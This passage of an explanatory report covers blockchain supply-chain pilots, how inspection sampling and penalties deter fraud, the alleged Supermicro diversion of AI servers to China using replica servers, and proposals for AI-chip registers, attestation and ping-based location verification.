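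Surveys of food projects found even fewer in regular use. *The Rise of Blockchain Technology in Agriculture and Food Supply Chains* (2019) examined about 50 projects and found four that companies had fully integrated into normal operations. Big companies ran all eight of the large-scale trials. More recently, Fraunhofer IML's *TRUSTyFOOD* found around 320 blockchain projects in food and farming, but only a few were moving into full operation.

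Finance and aid projects had similar results. A 2019 review of 33 projects by large companies, carried by Asia Insurance Post, found that at least a dozen had not gone beyond testing. One of these, a payment system from Nasdaq and Citigroup, worked in tests but would have cost more to adopt fully than it was worth, according to a person familiar with it. In 2018, three evaluation specialists searched the internet for the results of 43 blockchain projects, many of them promoted with grand claims, and found no documentation of the claimed results, according to ICTworks. Unpublished evaluations may exist, but a company with good results has good reason to publish them.

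Researchers who followed five blockchain start-ups for five years considered management more important. The successful founders made decisions centrally and looked for ideas outside the blockchain industry, according to *Blockchain startups are failing*, a University of Surrey press release (Gould, 2025). Gould also writes that up to 90% of start-ups' blockchain initiatives will fail, but a sample of five is too small to establish that rate.

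Vadgama and Tasca did not investigate why projects failed. Their figures show that moving from a pilot to regular use was hard, but not whether the cause was weak demand or doubtful data. Contour's Wegner said that "proofs of concept are always 100% successful," which is one reason to distrust the pilots themselves.

### When is a blockchain needed?

Many of these projects might have done better with an ordinary database. According to the flow chart in Wüst and Gervais's *Do you need a Blockchain?*, a blockchain is unnecessary if there are no data to store, if only one party writes them, if the parties can use a trusted intermediary that is always online, or if all the writers trust one another. A permissioned ledger makes sense when the writers are known but do not trust one another and have no such intermediary. If the writers are unknown, they need an open blockchain like Bitcoin's.

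ASX could have decided against a blockchain once it asked whether an intermediary could do the job, because ASX was already an intermediary. The answer is less clear for TradeLens, because rival carriers did not want Maersk to be the intermediary.

Wüst and Gervais argue that a blockchain adds little to a supply chain, because somebody still has to record that goods have arrived and are of the right quality. If the other companies do not trust whoever makes that entry, a ledger does not help them, because that person can enter anything. If they trust everyone who makes entries, they can share an ordinary database. The researchers allow that a secure technical link between goods and records could change this conclusion. Skuchain, a supply-chain blockchain company, told them that a single source of truth would be enough for most of its features.

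The argument is slightly oversimplified because trust is not all or nothing. A retailer may trust a lettuce grower's records until an outbreak gives the grower a reason to change them, and a ledger helps in that case. But the retailer could get much the same protection by having the grower send it a signed copy of the records every evening.

Gerard (2018), in a reply also called *Do you need a Blockchain?*, thinks Wüst and Gervais are too optimistic about blockchains. McKinsey's *Blockchain technology for supply chains* argues that shipping has only a few known parties, so a well-managed central database would be good enough. That is probably right technically, but somebody must own the database, and the carriers had trouble agreeing on who.

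### Was the technology just early?

Some defenders think these judgements came too soon. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, points out that factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power. On this view, most of the difficulty is in getting organisations that distrust each other to change how they work together, which would be slow with any technology. A venture investor made a similar case in 2020 in FreightWaves' *What is the state of blockchain in the supply chain?*, citing a forecast by the research firm Gartner that blockchain would not become fully scalable until 2028.

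DiCaprio argues in *Five Lesson from 2022's Blockchain Failures* that the technology did not cause the failures. DiCaprio was chief economist of R3, whose software both Marco Polo and Contour used, and so had an interest in that conclusion. The evidence from those two networks mostly supports it, since their banks' impatience and the lack of transactions were bigger problems than the software. It fits ASX less well.

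The early projects also produced useful results. Contour bought we.trade's rulebook, and pharmacy regulators took over MediLedger's directory. The Port of Barcelona's PierNext credited TradeLens with showing that a blockchain could solve several cargo-tracking problems. Talk of blockchain may also have brought competitors together to agree on data formats, which announcing a database project would not have done.

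But other companies can use a rulebook, a directory or a data format without a ledger. Komgo and MonetaGo moved away from blockchain after years of experience, which is evidence against the idea that the industry only needed more time. Mitigram, an ordinary marketplace for letters of credit, lost funding while investors favoured blockchain companies, according to DigFin. Joshua Kroeker, who helped to create Contour and later joined Mitigram, told DigFin that "blockchain for communications is dead", though he still saw a supporting role for ledgers in holding and paying for assets.

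### How many goods to inspect

Solving the data-entry problem requires somebody to check the goods, so better management would not have solved it. The checks in these industries differ in how many items they cover and what they can detect. European pharmacists scan prescription packs as they dispense them, but a scan detects only an invalid or reused number. GIA can detect a swapped diamond by comparing it with the record of the rough stone, but it examines only the stones that owners choose to send. A visitor to a tin mine can see whether anyone is digging, but cannot tell where the ore in a sack came from.

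Where checking everything would cost too much, inspectors can check a random sample. If a share *f* of a large shipment is false, each randomly chosen item is genuine with probability 1 − *f*. An inspection of *n* items therefore finds only genuine ones, and misses the fraud, with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 10% of the items are false, 20 checks miss the fraud with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.

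| Share of items that are false | Missed by 5 checks | Missed by 20 checks | Missed by 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 17% | 0.1% | Almost never |

The size of the shipment hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Twenty checks are about as informative for 10,000 bottles as for a million. Rare fraud takes more checks to find. If 1% of the bottles are fraudulent, an inspector needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

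The formula holds only if the inspector recognises every false item checked. If 10% of items are false and the inspector recognises only half of them, 20 checks miss the fraud 36% of the time, the same rate as if 5% were false and all were recognisable. If the false items are uncertified mangoes that no test can tell from certified ones, inspectors will not find the fraud even if they check every mango.

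The sample must also be random. An exporter who knows that inspectors take bags from beside the container doors can put the good coffee there. If inspectors open only suspicious containers, cheats may learn what looks suspicious.

### When checks deter fraud

Inspectors can also deter fraud. Someone who cares only about money won't cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty is greater than the gain. This assumes that anyone caught pays the penalty but keeps the gain.

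Finding some fraud in an industry is much easier than deterring each cheat. Suppose a certifier oversees 400 mango farms, of which 40 overstate their harvests, and makes surprise harvest counts at 20 farms chosen at random. If it can recognise an overstated harvest, it has about an 88% chance of catching at least one cheat. But each farm has only a 5% chance of a visit. A farm that would gain $6,000 by overstating its harvest and lose $60,000 if caught would still cheat, because its expected loss is only $3,000. To deter it, the certifier would have to visit more than 40 farms a season.

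Raising the penalty is another option, but penalties have limits. An exporter that ITSCI suspends can switch to another tagging scheme, so suspension may do it little harm. Safe Chain, the wholesaler whose owners resold more than $92 million of illegally obtained HIV drugs, agreed to forfeit $2.7 million. If its profit was even a tenth of those sales, the forfeit alone would not have deterred it, even if it had been certain of being caught. The owners' prison sentences are a much stronger deterrent.

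Signed records can reduce the number of inspections needed to deter cheating if they make the culprit easier to identify. Suppose a food authority's test detects added cow's milk in mozzarella 80% of the time, and the authority can identify the culprit from paper records in half of those cases. If cheating on a consignment earns $1,000 and the penalty is $10,000, the authority would have to test just over 25% of consignments to deter cheating. If each company tested the cheese on receipt and signed the result, and the authority could always identify the culprit from these records, it would have to test just over 12.5%.

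The better records would save the authority about $25,000 a year on 4,000 consignments at $50 a test, before counting the cost of the companies' own tests. Keeping the signed results in an ordinary database would save the same amount.

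## AI servers: the Supermicro diversion case

More inspections do not help if the inspectors cannot tell a real item from a fake. In August 2025, the American server manufacturer Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) audited a customer's warehouses in Southeast Asia to check that its AI servers were still there. US prosecutors say the customer had already sent the real servers to China and that the warehouses held non-working replicas. A contractor has since pleaded guilty to taking part in the scheme, while Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges against him.

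The prosecutors describe the servers' route and paperwork in enough detail to work out what a blockchain ledger would have contained, though they do not mention one.

### Why the servers needed a licence

The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Companies use these chips to train and run large AI models. The government requires a licence to export them because such computing power could add to China's military potential, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

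The policy has also loosened at times. In December 2025, the White House said it would allow sales of certain chips to approved buyers, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. The shipments in the Supermicro case took place before this, and nobody had a licence for them.

Nvidia designs the AI chips, and a factory in Taiwan usually makes them. A company such as Supermicro then builds a server around several of them, often eight, and sells it directly or through a distributor to the end user, the company that will run it. The same server may need an export licence for a buyer in China but not for one in another country, so the seller has to know who the end user is, and it normally learns this from the buyer's own documents. Diversion means sending the server to a different user or country from the one declared.

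### The alleged scheme

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was Supermicro's co-founder, a board member and a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name Supermicro, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns people who worked with it.

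According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly wrote false documents to convince Supermicro that Company-1 was the end user.

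Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice does not say how much of this went to China in total, but it alleges that at least $510 million did between late April and mid-May 2025. That is roughly $170 million a week, about seven times Company-1's average weekly purchases over the two years.

New US export restrictions were due on 13 May 2025, and Liaw allegedly wrote to a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Gerut (2026) quotes the message in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, a detailed account of the indictment.

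### Holds, audits and a hair dryer

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's export-compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. According to the indictment, as quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, the defendants "pressured" some of the compliance staff to approve shipments. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

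For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from within Supermicro. The August 2025 audit was supposed to be stricter, and Sun planned for about 100 workers, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. The workers set out replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun later told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Gerut adds that Supermicro's compliance employee was off site at the time, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. The replicas may therefore never have been examined carefully.

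Replicas are cheap compared with the diverted servers they stand in for. If a replica cost $1,000 to make and the real server was worth $400,000, the replica would cost 0.25% as much.

In December 2025, a US Commerce Department officer came to check whether Company-1 still had the exported servers. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas and used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes. Hot air softens many adhesives, making it easier to peel off a sticker in one piece. During the inspection, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm.

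The U.S. Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the officer believed it. In a letter to stakeholders, Supermicro (2026) described itself as a victim and said the schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". If the indictment is right, deception does not fully explain what happened, since one auditor was chosen for being friendly and other staff gave way to pressure from senior colleagues.

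In 2006, Supermicro pleaded guilty in a smaller case of the same kind, after illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. Its penalties came to about $455,000. According to Gerut, the sentencing memo called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes".

### Who has admitted what

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The original indictment charged him with only the first three. Press reports list the counts but not the facts Sun admitted. His plea is strong evidence that people conspired to divert the servers, but it does not establish how many replicas there were or what Liaw knew about them.

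Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was originally due to start on 2 November (Börse Express, *Super Micro Computer Aktie*, 2026). Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it has moved to March 2027 because Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Patel's claim that Sun peeled the stickers off shipping documents does not match the prosecutors' account, so the article is not very reliable and the new date needs confirmation from the court.

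Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun made a deal with prosecutors and that his sentencing is set for September 2027. Patel speculates that Sun might testify against Liaw. The timing would fit, because judges often wait to sentence cooperating defendants until they have testified. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

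### Charges in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with illegally exporting servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, AP reported. Focus Taiwan reported eight in *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Two of the defendants had worked for Supermicro, which said its cooperation with the authorities had led to their arrests.

Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Some of the defendants allegedly created fake websites and false information about the buyers.

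The prosecutors also accuse an Nvidia manager, whom they identify only by the family name Chang, of being the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. This is a different person from Supermicro's Steven Chang. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. If the allegation is true, stronger protection for signing keys would not have helped, because the manager had the authority to approve the release.

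According to the prosecutors' document, company staff must visit a customer that buys more than eight high-end servers. The batch that went through Japan, to a company some of the defendants had set up, contained exactly eight. That may be a coincidence, but someone who knew the rule could have chosen that number to avoid a visit.

Checks on buyers sometimes work. In another case, which involved a company in Thailand, US prosecutors charged three people. Nvidia said these buyers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs [graphics processing units] from us", as quoted in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia's statement does not show whether they could have bought the chips from somebody else.

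### What a ledger would have contained

If the indictment is accurate, and Supermicro, its carriers, its auditors and Company-1 had all used a permissioned ledger, the entries for one server would have looked like this.

| Entry | Who signs it | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Company-1 orders the server for its own use | Company-1 | No, the real buyer is in China |
| Supermicro approves the sale | Compliance staff | They did approve it, but relied on false papers |
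| The server and its chips have these serial numbers | Supermicro | Yes |
| The server has arrived at the warehouse | Carrier and Company-1 | Yes |
| The server has left for China | Nobody | No entry exists |
| The server is still in the warehouse | Auditor | No, the auditor saw a replica |

Authorised parties would have validly signed every entry in the table, but two of the entries are false. The most important event is missing because Company-1 had no reason to report it and the Chinese buyer would not have been a member.

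A quantity balance would have shown no discrepancy either. If Company-1 had recorded receiving 2,107 servers and selling none, it should have had 2,107 in stock, and the auditors would have counted 2,107. An inspector who scanned the stickers could have found each number on the ledger. The sticker linked each server to its record, and Sun allegedly used a hair dryer to move stickers.

Replica servers are easier to pass off than counterfeit medicines. Someone who refills a medicine bottle needs tablets that will satisfy a patient, but no customer was going to use the replica servers, so they only had to look right during an inspection.

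A ledger would have been of some use if compliance employees had signed each decision to lift a hold with a personal key. Nobody could later have hidden who made the decision, so an employee under pressure from a board member might have been more willing to refuse. Supermicro could get most of this benefit from an internal database that its executives could not edit.

Server manufacturers could also have used a shared ledger to add up each customer's purchases, as smelters could to add up purchases from a mine. The manufacturers could then have compared Company-1's total with the power available at its data centre. Since Company-1 allegedly had false leases, they would have needed to get the power figure from the landlord or the electricity company.

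### Switching one on

Plugging in a server would have been the simplest test. The replicas did not work, so if all 2,107 units were replicas, testing any one of them would have exposed the fraud. Visual inspection could have missed it even if the auditors had looked at every box.

Smugglers who expected this test could keep some real servers in the warehouse. If 107 of the 2,107 units were real, Company-1 would pass every time it chose which ones to test. If the inspector instead chose five at random, the chance that all five were real would be less than one in a million, by the sampling formula used earlier.

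Testing takes some effort because these servers need far more power than an ordinary warehouse socket provides. An inspector could bring a suitable power supply and start one server at a time without running it at full load. Smugglers might respond by putting a cheap working computer inside a Supermicro case and programming it to display the right chip model and serial number, so the inspector would then need a test that software cannot fake.

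Attestation lets an inspector verify a chip's identity. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips contain a private key that should never leave the chip, and Nvidia can confirm the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a new random number to sign, so a recording of an earlier answer won't work. Each chip also has its own key, so smugglers could not use one genuine chip to answer for 50 serial numbers, or pass several inspections by moving the same few servers between warehouses.

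Attestation would also have made Supermicro less dependent on a friendly auditor, because staff at its California headquarters could have sent the random numbers and checked the responses themselves.

However, a correct answer shows that the chip exists and that somebody can reach it, but not that it is in the warehouse. A replica with an internet connection could pass the question to the real server in China and return its answer. An honest inspector on site could prevent this by disconnecting the machine from all networks, including wireless ones, but Supermicro's staff could not do that from California. Location verification, which supporters of the Chip Security Act want to make routine, tries to solve this problem remotely.

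### Evidence the smugglers did not control

Company-1 could prepare its warehouses for an inspection, but some evidence of what it was doing, such as electricity records, was held elsewhere. If 2,107 servers each drew 10 kilowatts at full load, they would need about 21 megawatts, roughly as much as 17,000 American homes use on average. A company that claimed to be running them could not easily fake a bill that the inspector got directly from the electricity supplier.

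Company-1 avoided this test by presenting its servers as in storage, which should have raised questions. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on them normally wants to use them at once. A delay in building a data centre can be a legitimate reason for storage, but Supermicro could have visited the building site to check for one.

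Shipping records might also have revealed the diversion. If a server cost $400,000 and weighed 100 kilograms in its box, the $510 million worth that went to China in the spring of 2025 would have come to about 1,275 servers weighing nearly 130 tonnes. Somebody had to book trucks, ships or planes to carry them. A large flow of heavy electronics from Company-1's warehouses to China would have been suspicious even though the unmarked boxes hid their contents from handlers and the exporter could describe them falsely to customs. US officials would have needed records from foreign carriers or customs agencies to see that flow.

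Security cameras recorded Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas, and the U.S. Department of Justice published images from the footage. The department does not say when investigators obtained them. Footage can be strong evidence once someone knows which warehouse and day to check.

The scheme also involved too many people to be a well-kept secret. Sun's plan called for about 100 workers in August alone, besides the brokers, the logistics company and Company-1's executives. Any of them could have reported it, and a reward might have persuaded one to. In March 2025, one executive allegedly sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally."

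Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they considered likely to end up in China, including some from Dell and Supermicro. They put some trackers in the packaging and, in at least one case, inside the servers.

A tracker does not depend on anyone's honesty about the destination, but it has to stay with the server. Company-1's logistics company would have thrown away any tracker in the original packaging when it repacked the servers in unmarked boxes. A tracker inside the server would have stayed with it unless someone opened the case and searched for it. Officials have to choose shipments in advance, because they cannot secretly fit and monitor a device in every server that leaves a factory. The published accounts of the Supermicro charges do not mention a tracker.

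### How many chips reach China?

Nobody has an official count of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on public evidence, such as news reports of smuggling, which misses undiscovered deals and may count others twice.

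At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would buy 6,250 servers, or 50,000 chips. That is a little more than a third of the CNAS median, although Company-1's purchases were spread over two years and some of the servers may not have gone to China. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case would contain only 592 chips. In early October 2026, according to Constantin, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. At the same price, those servers would contain about 6,000 chips.

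The low end of the CNAS range could be right even though Company-1 alone may have bought five times that many chips, because the estimate covers only 2024 and Company-1 may have done most of its buying in 2025. CRN reports that Supermicro earned $99.7 million from Company-1 in the last quarter of its 2024 financial year, enough for about 2,000 chips. Monthly figures for Company-1's orders, which Supermicro must have, would help to settle the question.

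## AI chips: registers and location checks

Supermicro's order book could show how many servers Company-1 bought, but not where they went afterwards, and it covers only one manufacturer's customers. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, also has no reliable way to know where advanced chips end up after the first export.

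Some researchers would start with a register that lists the owner and location of every advanced chip. Others, including several members of Congress, want location verification, which means checking where a chip is after its sale. The two work better together, because a chip's location is more informative when there is a record of where the chip should be.

### What a register would contain

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that each entry in a chip register could hold the chip's serial number, the company that bought it, and the place or country where it runs. IAPS credits the idea to the researchers Shavit and Baker, who each proposed it in 2023.

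Advanced chips are easier to register than most of the goods in earlier sections. A handful of companies design and make them, so the first entry can come from a manufacturer that knows exactly how many it has produced. The chips are also expensive. If an eight-chip server sells for $400,000, each chip accounts for up to $50,000 of that, so spending $10 on its records would add 0.02% to the price.

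According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies in the past sometimes had employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination. This was expensive and open to abuse, and nobody could do it for millions of chips.

The later entries would come from more companies. Jacob Feldgoise is a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can exploit each sale.

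| Event | Who would probably enter it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer and factory | Little, because their counts should agree |
| Installation in a server | Server manufacturer | A clerk enters the wrong serial number |
| Sale to a data centre | Manufacturer or distributor | The buyer is a shell company |
| Resale | Old and new owners | Neither reports it |
| Scrapping | Last owner | The chip still works |

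### Chips that leave the records

The mango farm in the first section cheated by bringing in fruit from outside. A dishonest chip distributor can't do that, because only a few factories can make the chips. If the distributor bought 800 and recorded selling 1,000, a quantity balance would immediately show the discrepancy.

Chip smugglers, by contrast, start with genuine, correctly registered chips and want to move them without changing the record. As with Company-1's servers, a quantity balance won't reveal the move if the owner reports no sales, so someone has to check that the chips are still where the record says they are.

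Resale is the simplest case. If a data centre in Malaysia sells 500 used chips to a broker and reports nothing, the register will still list the data centre as the owner. The government could discourage this by holding the recorded owner responsible for the chips until both sides confirm the sale. An owner who could not produce the chips would have to explain why. This works only if the owner is still in business and within reach of a court.

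A shell company exists on paper but has little or no real business. Its entry in the register could still be accurate in every detail: the company exists, it paid for the chips and they arrived at its address. But its claim that it will use the chips would be false, and its directors may have closed it by the time anyone asks.

Smugglers can plausibly explain missing chips by claiming they failed and were scrapped. If 5% of chips normally fail each year, an operator with 10,000 chips and only 200 failures could report the expected 500 and sell the other 300 for about $15 million. The register could require owners to return failed chips to the manufacturer, which could count them and check their markings.

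### Would a blockchain help?

IAPS describes a centralised register, and there appears to be no prominent proposal to put one on a blockchain. A government database is probably the better choice for American export controls. BIS already has legal authority over the exporters, so companies that distrust each other need only report to it. A trusted intermediary like BIS makes a blockchain unnecessary under the test Wüst and Gervais proposed.

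A shared ledger could also make companies less willing to take part. Nvidia would not want a competitor to have a copy of its customer list, even an encrypted one. A ledger would make it harder for a bribed official to change an entry without being noticed, but so would a signed nightly copy held by another agency.

A ledger might be more useful if rival states had to share the register. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS report by Avellar, suggests that methods developed for export controls could later help governments monitor international agreements on AI. If the United States and China agreed to limit the number of chips each used to train large models, neither would accept a register that the other could edit, and they might not agree on a third party to run it.

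With a shared ledger, each government would hold a full copy. If one later removed 50,000 chips from its January declaration, the others would notice. Two governments could do the same by exchanging signed lists, but among 20, a ledger would save a lot of comparing.

Governments may not want rivals to know where all their chips are. A government could therefore put only a hash of each site's chip list on the ledger and show inspectors the list when they visited. If the list matched the hash, the inspectors would know that nobody had rewritten it after learning which site they had chosen. This use of a tamper-evident record works between parties that have no common authority.

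The ledger would still omit any chips that a government never declared. To find those, inspectors would need other evidence, such as factory output, imports of chipmaking equipment and unexplained electricity use.

### A key instead of a label

An individual mango can be identified only by its label. A diamond can be recognised from its measurements, but only by someone who has the stone and a scanner. A chip can be identified remotely, because it can store a secret key and use it to respond to queries.

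This attestation could have exposed the replica servers. The manufacturer would enter each chip's public key beside its serial number in a register, so that officials could check a chip's signed reply against its entry. The link between a chip and its serial number would no longer depend on a sticker that smugglers can move with a hair dryer.

IAPS compares this with mobile phones. Each phone sends a unique number when it joins a network, and the network can refuse a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones. A chip's private key is stronger identification than a phone's number because the chip never transmits the key.

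A correct signature does not show where the chip is, since a replica could relay the question to a real chip in China. But relaying adds a delay that the checker can measure.

### Timing the reply

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends back the signature. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives, then checks it. Since nobody could have known the number in advance, the chip cannot have prepared its reply early.

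No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most about 150*t* km away. Light in a glass fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, so for an ordinary cable the limit is about 100*t* km.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a correct reply from a chip in 3 ms. The chip must be within 450 km, or within about 300 km if the signal went through fibre. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, would take at least 13 ms at the speed of light, and about 20 ms through a perfectly straight fibre. The chip therefore cannot be in Hainan, or anywhere else in China.

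Smugglers could make a chip in Singapore seem farther away by delaying its reply, but this would gain them nothing. To make a chip in Hainan seem to be in Singapore, they would have to send a signal faster than light.

The result is approximate. The area within 450 km of Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the check would not detect a move from a data centre in Singapore to one in Malaysia. A second server could narrow the area. If the chip also answered a server in Kuala Lumpur within 1 ms, it would have to be within 150 km of that city.

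According to IAPS, finding a chip anywhere in the world is difficult and requires many well-placed servers. Showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country is much easier, and IAPS thinks this is probably worth doing as soon as possible. It estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

| Method | Typical precision, according to IAPS | Main weakness |
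|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Cheap equipment can fake the signals, which may also be weak inside a data centre |
| Nearby networks, such as phone masts and wifi | 50 to 500 metres | Relies on insecure public infrastructure |
| Timing a signed reply | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs trusted servers near the chip |

The least precise method is the most useful here because it is the hardest to fake, and export officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in rather than which building. Precision matters more when a data centre is close to a border. If a chip is supposed to be 100 km from China, even a server in the same building would have to receive the chip's reply in less than 0.67 ms to rule out a move across the border.

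### Slow replies from honest chips

Internet connections are slower than the theoretical limit because data takes indirect routes and waits in queues. A chip in Singapore might sometimes take 20 ms to answer a server in the same city. That delay would be too long to rule out a move, but it would not show that anyone had moved the chip.

If congestion delays a reply, the server can repeat the request, because a chip at its registered location needs only one fast reply to pass. If congestion made 10% of replies too slow, and each delay were independent, the chance of five slow replies in a row would be 1 in 100,000. A chip in Hainan would fail every time. A change that slows every reply, such as a new cable route, would still require an investigation.

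The measured delay also includes the chip's own computing time. If the chip took 12 ms to sign the number, the check could only show that it was within 1,800 km, even if it was in the next room. Designers therefore have to make the timed step fast.

Verifiers also have to choose what signal speed to assume. They could set tighter limits by studying how long ordinary internet traffic takes, but IAPS warns that a private fibre line can be faster. A verifier that assumed ordinary delays could then conclude that a distant chip is closer than it is. Assuming the speed of light avoids this error but enlarges the circle where the chip could be.

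### What the method assumes

The most important assumption is that the private key stays inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which would answer location checks correctly and quickly while the real chip worked in China. Stealing one key would hide only one chip, so smugglers with thousands of chips would need a method that worked repeatedly. A flaw in the chips' shared design could provide such a method, and the manufacturer would have to fix it quickly.

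The location check also depends on the servers reporting accurate times. A server that someone had moved or taken over could report a false one. Operators can reduce this risk by having the servers measure their distances from one another, since a moved server would take longer than expected to respond to some of the others.

The chip must also be switched on and connected. Avellar notes that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The method could not have confirmed that Company-1 had the servers it claimed to be storing. But if more than 2,000 expensive servers had gone months without connecting, Supermicro would have had a reason to ask for some to be plugged in.

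Suppose a register lists 10,000 chips in Malaysia. Of these, 9,400 respond quickly enough and 600 do not respond at all. The owners say the 600 are all either broken or in storage. That is true of 500, but the other 100 are in China. Inspectors who asked to see 30 chips chosen at random from all 10,000 would have about a 74% chance of missing the fraud. If they chose the 30 at random from the 600 that did not respond, the chance would be about 0.4%.

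Timing is therefore most useful for choosing where to inspect. Avellar similarly recommends starting with automatic checks and using video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. This matters because BIS has few inspectors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. According to Avellar, the Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, and even that would not be enough.

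Some proposals go further and would have a chip shut down or run more slowly if nobody could verify its location. This would make a diverted chip less valuable even if officials never found it. It would also slow or disable honest customers' chips whenever a broken cable prevented verification, so the operators would need to allow plenty of time for repairs.

### CSET's comparison

In 2026, Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published a study of the available methods, *Tracking AI Chips*. Feldgoise summarised it for Tavenner. The researchers reviewed five kinds of check:

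- physical inspections, in which someone visits the chips
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and ping-based verification

They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

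A GPS device reports its own position, so someone who can deceive or control the device can choose what it reports. Video has a similar problem because the owner supplies the pictures. Avellar still includes video inspections among the workable options because they are cheaper than visits, but acknowledges that an owner could stage one or generate the footage with AI. A video call can help rule out an innocent explanation, but a smuggler who expects the call can prepare for it.

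CSET approves of physical inspections, but the audits of Company-1 suggest that a visit is secure only if the inspector chooses the chips and tests them.

To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. In every scenario, ping-based verification detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

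One reason for this result is probably that a server can check chips more often than an inspector can. If an inspector visits a data centre every January, a chip that leaves in February can be missing for 11 months before anyone notices. A server can query the chip every day for almost nothing.

The ten million scenarios are combinations of assumptions, not observations. They show that the result does not depend on one particular guess, such as the price of a visit, but not how well the method works against real smugglers, because nobody has run it on a large scale against people trying to defeat it. BIS could get better evidence from a trial by placing chips in several countries, asking a specialist team to disguise their locations, and publishing how many the system found.

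CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, with inspections supplementing ping-based checks. Feldgoise does not expect this to stop smuggling. He says it would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, though nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. By one estimate, more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, so even a modest reduction would involve a lot of computing power.

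### The Chip Security Act

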